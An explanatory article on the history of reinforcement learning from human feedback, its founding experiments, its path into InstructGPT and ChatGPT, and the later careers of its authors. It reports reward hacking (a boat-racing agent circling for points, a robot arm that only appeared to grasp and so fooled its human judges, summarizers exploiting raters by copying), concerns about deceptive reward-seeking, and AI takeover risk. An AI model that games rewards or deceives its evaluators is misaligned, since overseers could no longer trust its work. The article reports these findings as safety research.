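# What became of the researchers behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether their work served safety or commerce

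## How learning from human preferences works and why safety researchers began it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to do well according to those predictions instead of a score that a programmer wrote. A small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the method between 2017 and 2022, starting with video games and simulated robots and moving on to language models. RLHF is now a standard part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on text to make it a usable product.

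Safety researchers started this work to make progress on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend, including when those people cannot easily check its work. But people will also pay for a system that does what they want, and some in the safety field have argued that RLHF was in practice capabilities research, meaning work that mainly makes AI systems more able or more useful. The researchers' later careers and their current views of the work are relevant to that dispute.

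### The trouble with a hand-written reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) tries things out, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Somebody has to write the reward function, the rule that computes this reward, and can get it wrong even in a game with a score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. They assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course. Clark and Amodei thought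 that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented this.

Amodei had already worked on the general problem with five co-authors, including Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. Such a robot might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Amodei and his co-authors called this reward hacking.

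Amodei and colleagues also raised the problem that careful judgement takes time. The robot's owner wants something like an office they would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody can spend a few hours on every training example. So developers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the agent can exploit the gap between that check and the real aim. Amodei and colleagues called the search for better ways to use limited time for careful judgement "scalable oversight". The term has since come to mean methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, which is a harder problem than a shortage of time.

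One way to do without a reward function is to show the agent what to do and have it copy. The equivalent for language models is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate example answers, with no reward signal. But copying requires someone who can do the task, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that a person can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a non-human body. A person can still watch the robot and say whether it is doing well, but reinforcement learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having a human score all of it would have been too expensive.

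### The method, step by step

Their answer was to spend the human judgements on training a second network and let that network do the bulk of the scoring. The procedure has four parts:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random.
2. The software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't tell. The software discards the "can't tell" answers.
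3. The second network, the reward model, adjusts its scores to fit the choices collected so far.
4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn a high score from the reward model.

All of this runs at once, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour and the reward model keeps updating.

The person compares clips and never gives them a numerical score. The researchers found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on getting more out of limited human judgement, adds that comparisons can become stricter as a system improves, while a fixed scoring scale would need constant readjustment.

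To get from comparisons back to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model assigns a score to each moment of a clip. Write R(A) for the total over clip A and R(B) for the total over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

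The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, because exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the expected result. Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the probability, and the researchers had to set the scale of the scores before passing them to the agent.

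Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. In the case above, with A ahead by 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A. If the person chose B, it is about 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip and pulls the two scores together.

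People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however much better one clip is.

They also trained several reward models side by side, three in most experiments, and averaged their outputs. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. When the team tested this method against picking pairs at random, it performed worse on some tasks.

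The basic design is still in use. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues fit a reward model to people's choices and train a language model on its output. They also still aim to use less human data.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real reward from the agent. In the Atari games, they covered the on-screen score. As benchmarks, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward, and a version of their method in which a program that knew the real reward made the comparisons instead of a person.

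With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to just as efficient, depending on the task. But on a four-legged "ant" they were better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the ant stood upright, which proved a useful hint. These results deserve some caution because each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and on two of the tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback, for lack of time.

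Results on the Atari games were more mixed. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human choices beat the one trained on the real score, because people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, while the score rose only when the agent passed one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because one-to-two-second clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter than the paper in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, where they wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

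The backflip became the best-known result, and it came closest to the method's purpose because no reward function existed for it. The researchers themselves compared about 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, and a one-legged simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. OpenAI's staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and found the result "a lot less elegant". Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300.

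Published versions of the paper give different figures for how much of the agent's behaviour people had to look at. In the abstract on the conference website, Christiano and colleagues put the share at "about 0.1%" of the agent's interactions, and DeepMind's announcement has the same figure. In the conference PDF and the preprint, they wrote "less than 1%". Judging by the settings in the preprint's appendix, "less than 1%" is about right and 0.1% looks too low. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, or about 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of footage out of roughly 70 hours, which is just over 1%.

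Either way, the cost had fallen a lot. In a footnote to the preprint of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the authors estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Human judgement now cost about as much as computing, and the authors thought that reducing its cost further would bring diminishing returns.

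Two failures matter more for safety than the scores do. In Pong, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Those early comparisons had not covered such behaviour, so the reward model overrated it. Continued feedback fixes this, at least in Pong. In the other case, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons without those lines would not have helped, because the people making them could not see that the arm was not holding the object. A reward model learns which behaviour looks good to its judges, so it is reliable only when they can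 tell whether the behaviour is actually good.

### Why begin with something so simple

Christiano expected that difficulty from the start. When he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described his aim as learning to measure how well machines do what humans want, even once the machines surpass human intelligence. Simple RLHF cannot do that alone. He and others hoped to do it with schemes such as iterated amplification, in which a person works with AI assistants to judge a slightly stronger AI and then repeats the process, and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

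All of these schemes learn from expensive human judgement, which is why Christiano began the 2017 project. By his account, most machine-learning researchers he had spoken to, and many alignment researchers, thought this kind of training was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. Researchers also couldn't build the elaborate versions until the simple one worked. He wanted to get the simple one working so that people could study where it fails and would have a reason to fix it. He had considered using only computer-generated feedback in the first experiments, but Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

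Christiano gave this account after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous and controversial, but documents from the time support it. In slides from January 2017, five months before the paper, he listed "Expert trains weak RL agent" as step 1 of a longer scheme. In step 2 the expert and the agent work together to find better decisions, and the remaining steps repeat the process. The 2016 agenda also proposed experiments much like the ones that followed, first on Atari with only a handful of reward signals, then on tasks such as robot locomotion with a human supplying the rewards. At DeepMind, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) later based a research direction for alignment on learning a reward from users' feedback.

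The same documents show that the researchers knew the work would be useful beyond safety. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a good way to learn from sparse rewards would probably help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety". The 2017 paper closes by calling its result a step towards "practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks". Neither passage is about chatbots or casts doubt on the safety motive.

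### The 29 authors

Four founding papers, the one from 2017 and three on language models from 2019, 2020 and 2022, carry the names of 29 different people.

| Founding paper | Authors appearing for the first time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, games and simulated robots | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei | 6 |
| 2019, language models | Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Alec Radford, Geoffrey Irving | 11 |
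| 2020, summarization | Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss | 14 |
| 2022, following instructions | Sandhini Agarwal, Diogo Almeida, Amanda Askell, Jacob Hilton, Xu Jiang, Fraser Kelton, Luke Miller, Pamela Mishkin, Alex Ray, John Schulman, Maddie Simens, Katarina Slama, Carroll Wainwright, Peter Welinder, Chong Zhang | 29 |

Five of the researchers led the work. Christiano and Amodei led it at OpenAI, and Leike and Legg led it at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and the next year started the team that applied the method to language models, intending to move on to debate.

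The other 24 joined a line of research whose purpose someone else had set. Those who were new to safety research learned it by collecting comparisons, fitting reward models and finding out what went wrong. The 24 are the more instructive group for anyone who mentors newcomers to the field, but their backgrounds and roles varied. Schulman had co-written the 2016 agenda, so he was not a novice. Ray's name is on OpenAI's 2017 announcement, five years before it appears on a founding paper. Brown seems to have handled some of the day-to-day running of the first experiments (the contractors' instructions gave "@tom" as the person to message when the clips ran out), and by the time of the conference he was at Google Brain, another AI laboratory. The 2022 paper alone has 20 authors, and being one of so many is poor evidence of why someone joined or what they learned.

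## How the OpenAI team's work moved from safety research into a product, 2017 to 2022

Once the method worked on games and simulated robots, Christiano wanted to try it on language models, which he thought were the most important setting for studying alignment. He planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of iterated amplification by about the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected.

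In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped Christiano build a first prototype. It used LSTMs, an older and weaker kind of network than the transformers behind GPT and its successors, and the results didn't look promising enough to justify a bigger version. Irving, who arrived around then, was even more convinced that language was the right area to work on. The larger team he started in 2018 spent much of its effort on software for training language models, because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the model the team would use.

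### 2019: summarizers that learned to copy

The team's first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. Contractors from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. Judges preferred a model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happy tone and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices did no better.

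Summarization was harder. The team collected 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues were right to find this worrying, because their model had become what they called a "smart copier". It skipped the opening pleasantries of a post and then copied whole sentences from the text, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A trivial program that always copied the first three sentences beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

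The instructions told contractors to mark down inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source themselves, they found 26 and 29 accurate ones from the copying model, against 8 and 19 from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Copying is also quick to check, and the researchers suspected that some contractors were looking for it instead of judging the summary as a whole. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a contractor agreed only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 46% for researchers and contractors, which the appendix lists as the agreement between two contractors.)

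Unlike the people judging the robot arm in 2017, who could not see what was wrong, these contractors could easily have spotted a copied summary. But nobody had told them that copying mattered, a problem that better instructions and closer supervision could fix.

The 2019 work also added a part that the later language models kept. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

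R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text the model produces and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives that text, ρ(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose training has made a summary 1,000 times more likely. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with β at 0.1, the team's setting for news articles, the penalty is about 0.7 points. That is substantial, because the team had scaled the scores so that one point was one standard deviation across the starting model's outputs. The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and machine-learning papers call this term the KL penalty.

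A bug showed what this penalty does. Someone reorganizing the code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Because contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished.

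Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the work was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, they argued that imitation alone can't correct the errors a model makes when generating its own text, and named dialogue as a task where this would matter. On safety, they argued that debate and amplification require people and models to communicate in ordinary language. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team.

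### 2020: a method that seemed ready for production

Under Christiano the team was called Reflection. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), repeated the summarization experiment with much better human data. The team now sent contractors large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches, instead of collecting judgements continuously during training. This made it easier to catch careless work. According to OpenAI, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. It also trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held one-to-one video calls. Contractors then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2019 ones because each judgement was a choice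 between two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

The team first trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on about 123,000 Reddit posts to imitate the summaries that the posters had written. It then collected almost 65,000 human comparisons of summaries and applied RLHF, with a penalty for drifting from the model trained to imitate.

Contractors preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries, since contractors liked length. Contractors also gave its summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written ones and 20% for those from a supervised model of the same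 size.

The method clearly worked, but the comparison with supervised fine-tuning was uneven. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the models trained with human feedback also learned from thousands of hours of carefully managed human judgement. A fairer test would have spent the same money on good example summaries and trained a model to imitate them, but Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford it. Their result therefore does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from paying for better data, which matters for any claim about what RLHF added commercially.

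They also weakened the penalty in stages to test what happens when a model trains too hard against its reward model. Contractors liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. In one example, a 28-year-old had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in abuse.

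Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI, since more capable systems would make mistakes that were harder to spot and more dangerous. They were "particularly interested" in extending human feedback to tasks where people can't easily judge the output. But they also listed tasks the existing method could handle, beginning with dialogue. Christiano later described the paper as polishing the 2019 result until it seemed ready for production.

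### One team of seven with two aims

By then OpenAI had a product that needed the method. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger language model, through an API, a service that lets customers' software send text to the model and receive text back. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a customer asks. Leike later gave Fortune (2022) an example. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang, because a list of such requests could plausibly appear on a web page.

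The idea of using RLHF to fix this came from the safety team. Long Ouyang said in *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview published by the software company Arize, that some members of the team thought of it immediately after the API came out. Ryan Lowe added that Christiano wrote the original proposal. Ouyang said the team had developed the method with "slightly different motivations". It wanted to bring models more in line with what people want, which sometimes made them better as a side effect.

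When Christiano advertised for one or two new colleagues later in 2020, the team had seven members, all of them on the summarization paper: Christiano himself, Stiennon, Ouyang, Ziegler, Lowe, Jeffrey Wu and Chelsea Voss. He put the division of effort at:

- 20% on applying basic alignment methods to the API
- 60% on extending the methods to tasks too hard for people to judge, at that point by training models to summarize more text than the contractors had time to read, with weaker models helping to check stronger ones
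- 20% on conceptual research about tasks that nobody yet knew how to supervise, together with experiments on debates between people

Christiano told applicants that GPT-3's "misalignment matters to OpenAI's bottom line". He presented this as a reason for safety researchers to join, because the people deploying the model would care whether the team succeeded. He also hoped that ideas would move up the list from concept to prototype to deployment, as practice for fitting alignment work into far more powerful systems. So he saw the API work as part of the safety plan. He was recruiting on a forum for alignment researchers, so he had a reason to emphasize safety, and the percentages are a manager's rough figures. But he also told readers that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, still thought the team was "pretty doomed".

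Until the summarization paper, nobody on the team had to choose between safety and commerce, because studying harder safety problems and building a more helpful model required the same work. The researchers had to get reinforcement learning running on large language models, find contractors whose judgement they could trust, and stop the model from exploiting the reward model.

In late 2020 and 2021, the work split in two. Some of it aimed to make RLHF useful in a product, which meant reliably handling the wide range of things customers ask for, on tasks where a contractor can tell a good answer from a bad one. The rest aimed to find out what RLHF could not do, which required tasks that contractors struggle to judge. Ouyang gave the example of a model that reviews computer code. A contractor might need a very long time to decide whether the review was good, or might not be able to decide at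 all. Progress on the API work showed up quickly in what customers and contractors preferred, while the harder tasks had no trustworthy measure, and that lack was itself the research problem. An engineer could contribute to both, but work on one no longer automatically advanced the other.

Some members of the team went to work on production, where Lowe ended up leading them, and by Christiano's account they became a separate team. Others continued with tasks that people could judge only with help from AI, such as summarizing whole books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which includes Irving's time running the language-model team. Leike took over from him. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, introduced Leike as having spent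 the previous four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained with human feedback help people judge more capable ones.

The division wasn't clean. The 2022 paper on the production work credits a single Alignment team, the new name for Reflection, with both Lowe and Leike as leads. But in August 2022 Jacob Hilton, one of that paper's authors, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that OpenAI had teams for "practical alignment", on the models it was deploying, and "scalable alignment", on models beyond human supervision, and that they worked closely together. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published the same month, likewise described learning from human feedback and helping people to evaluate AI as parts of one programme. Hilton counted four of the seven Reflection members still at OpenAI, and none at Anthropic, the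 AI company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded.

### 2022: InstructGPT

The production work led to InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they made it, with about 40 contractors and three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised fine-tuning. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
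2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models, best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons between pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was a quick way to gather them. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the preferences.
3. The imitating model then practised on 31,000 further prompts, with no human answers attached, and learned to write what the reward model scored highly. As in 2020, it paid a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of step 1, here charged at every token (a word or part of a word).

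For step 3 the team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Radford and others at OpenAI had published in 2017. The 2019 and 2020 papers had also used it. Training with PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests. During reinforcement learning, the team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, predicting ordinary text, which mostly fixed the problem.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. According to a footnote in the preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people had typed them into the API's test page for earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained only on example answers. So OpenAI had given users an instruction-following model before it had the RLHF version. It then used their requests as material for the RLHF research, so by this stage the research depended on the product as well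 as the product on the research.

The best-known result is that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

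The 85% reflects all three steps together. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 did worst, GPT-3 with examples did better, the model from step 1 did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning did best. The imitation in step 1 therefore accounts for some of the improvement that people usually credit to RLHF.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 took far less computing than its original training. The team measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 of these. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and its reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6% of the original amount. These figures leave out the contractors' wages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training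 larger ones.

That conclusion can support either side of the later dispute. The team worried about an "alignment tax", the loss of performance or extra expense that might deter developers from using a safer method, and it had found a method with hardly any. That is good news for anyone who wants companies to adopt alignment techniques. The same figures also meant that a company selling access to a language model could use RLHF to improve its product very cheaply.

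The safety results were more modest. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. In most cases it did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps its greatest limitation. Lowe also told Arize he worried that, in the longer term, a more powerful model might find deceptive ways to earn a high reward, though he didn't think models had reached that point.

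### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The next product was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Christiano, who had left almost two years earlier, thought John Schulman's team had built it. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had co-written the InstructGPT paper, but he had not been one of the seven in Reflection.

OpenAI (2022) said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected the data. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, which it had rewritten as dialogue, and used the result for supervised fine-tuning. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot to provide data for a reward model,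 and OpenAI repeated the process several times.

The research team had worked out the main steps by the time of ChatGPT, whose main additions were conversational data, a stronger starting model and a free chat page. Lowe remarked that the underlying model had been available for much of the year but became popular only once people could use it for free as an assistant.

ChatGPT also had some of the method's known faults. It was often too wordy, and OpenAI attributed this to trainers who preferred longer answers and to training too hard against a reward model. The Reflection team had measured both in 2020, and OpenAI cited the team's summarization paper.

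Schulman is listed first in the credits for ChatGPT, which include ten of the 29 people who wrote the founding papers. The InstructGPT paper was the first of these for six of the ten, including Schulman. Ouyang, Lowe and Voss had been in Reflection, and only Leike had worked on the original 2017 experiments.

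## Authors who went on to safety research, evaluation, government and public criticism

Not everyone who helped build ChatGPT went on to a career in products. Leike, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright appear in its credits, and all three had left OpenAI by June 2024. Leike went to run safety research at a competitor, and Hilton went to do theoretical research at a non-profit. Hilton and Wainwright also joined public challenges to OpenAI's conduct.

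They are among thirteen founding authors who did safety or policy research, at least for a time, after their first founding paper, or who publicly criticized AI companies. Staff pages often stay online after people leave the jobs listed, so the table gives a date for each job.

| Author | Work after the first founding paper | Post, with the date of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center (ARC), US AI Safety Institute | Executive director of ARC, member of the OpenAI Foundation board, part-time US government adviser (November 2026) |
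| Jan Leike | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Leads Alignment Science at Anthropic (March 2026) |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute | Co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution (June 2026) |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI, ARC | Vice-president of research at ARC (2026) |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI, Redwood Research, METR | Not known |
| Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI | Not known; had left OpenAI by April 2025 |
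| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI | Not known; had left OpenAI by June 2024 |
| Nisan Stiennon | OpenAI | Not known; had left OpenAI by August 2022 |
| Katarina Slama | OpenAI | Not known; at OpenAI in December 2023 |
| Pamela Mishkin | OpenAI | Not known; at OpenAI in December 2023 |
| Sandhini Agarwal | OpenAI | Not known for 2026; at OpenAI in August 2025 |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind (April 2025) |
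| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Not known; at DeepMind in 2018 |

### Christiano's route back to OpenAI

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 and founded ARC, a non-profit, the same year. There he kept working on how to judge outputs that people cannot check, a problem that had come up with the robot arm in 2017 and that RLHF had left unsolved. ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), examined how to get a model to disclose what it knows about a scene when someone has tampered with the camera that people rely on.

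ARC also started a group to test what AI models could do on their own. The group later became a separate organization, METR. Christiano was a technical adviser and board member at METR but no longer has any role there, according to METR's short biography, *Paul Christiano*.

In 2024 Paul Christiano joined the US government as head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. His job, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano*, was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. These tests look for dangerous things a model can do, whereas a reward model predicts how much people would like a model's output. His experience of training language models was presumably useful, but the job used little of the human-feedback method itself.

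He held that post until 2026 and still advises the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), about one day a week. His main job is at ARC, where he returned as executive director in 2026. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), by the career-advice non-profit and podcast producer 80,000 Hours, calls ARC's current research a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

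In September 2026 he also returned to OpenAI, this time in an oversight role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its non-profit parent. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a full member only of the non-profit's board and a non-voting observer on the company's. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The Foundation said that in his government role he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Evaluating models had been his main work there, so the government loses much of the expertise it hired him for.

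When Christiano took the seat, he said that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also said that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

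He went further that November in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". He thought the odds would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He told the audience that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past cases from which to calculate such a number, so this is one experienced person's judgement. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

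Anyone who had worked on the 2017 paper would have recognized part of his reasoning. 80,000 Hours summarized that part as a worry that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

### Why Leike left OpenAI

Leike took over OpenAI's alignment research when Christiano left. In July 2023 the company put him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

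Both leaders resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike, in a series of posts on X, gave several reasons for going:

- He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, and they had reached a breaking point.
- His team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which made its research harder and harder to do.
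- He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects on society.

The line that most people remember, as Fortune (2024) quoted it, was that safety at OpenAI "has taken a backseat to shiny products".

This is one side's account of a dispute inside a company, but outside reporting gives some support to the complaint about computing power. Fortune also reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to giving it its 20%. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment as a separate team within days of the resignations. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. It is harder to tell from outside how far the company's safety culture had declined.

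Leike helped OpenAI turn RLHF into a product, and his website lists InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4 among his work. In 2020, safety research and commercial work had needed the same experiments, but by 2024 they were competing for computing power. Leike objected to this competition, not to the earlier product work, because he thought his team, which studied models that people can't supervise, was losing.

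At the end of May 2024 he joined Anthropic, another commercial laboratory that sells chatbots. Fortune quoted his announcement that his new team would work on scalable oversight, "weak-to-strong generalization" and automating alignment research. Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, in the hope that the strong model ends up better than the weaker one. People may one day be in the weaker model's position, having to supervise systems more capable than they are.

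In December 2025, Jan Leike's profile at MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, still listed him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from March 2026, describes him as leading the team.

Leike has changed his subject the least of the founding authors. On his website he describes his research as training AI to follow human intent on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly, which was also the aim of his 2018 agenda at DeepMind. But he now sounds more hopeful than Christiano. He told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models", so they needn't get everything right the first time.

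### Irving's move out of the laboratories

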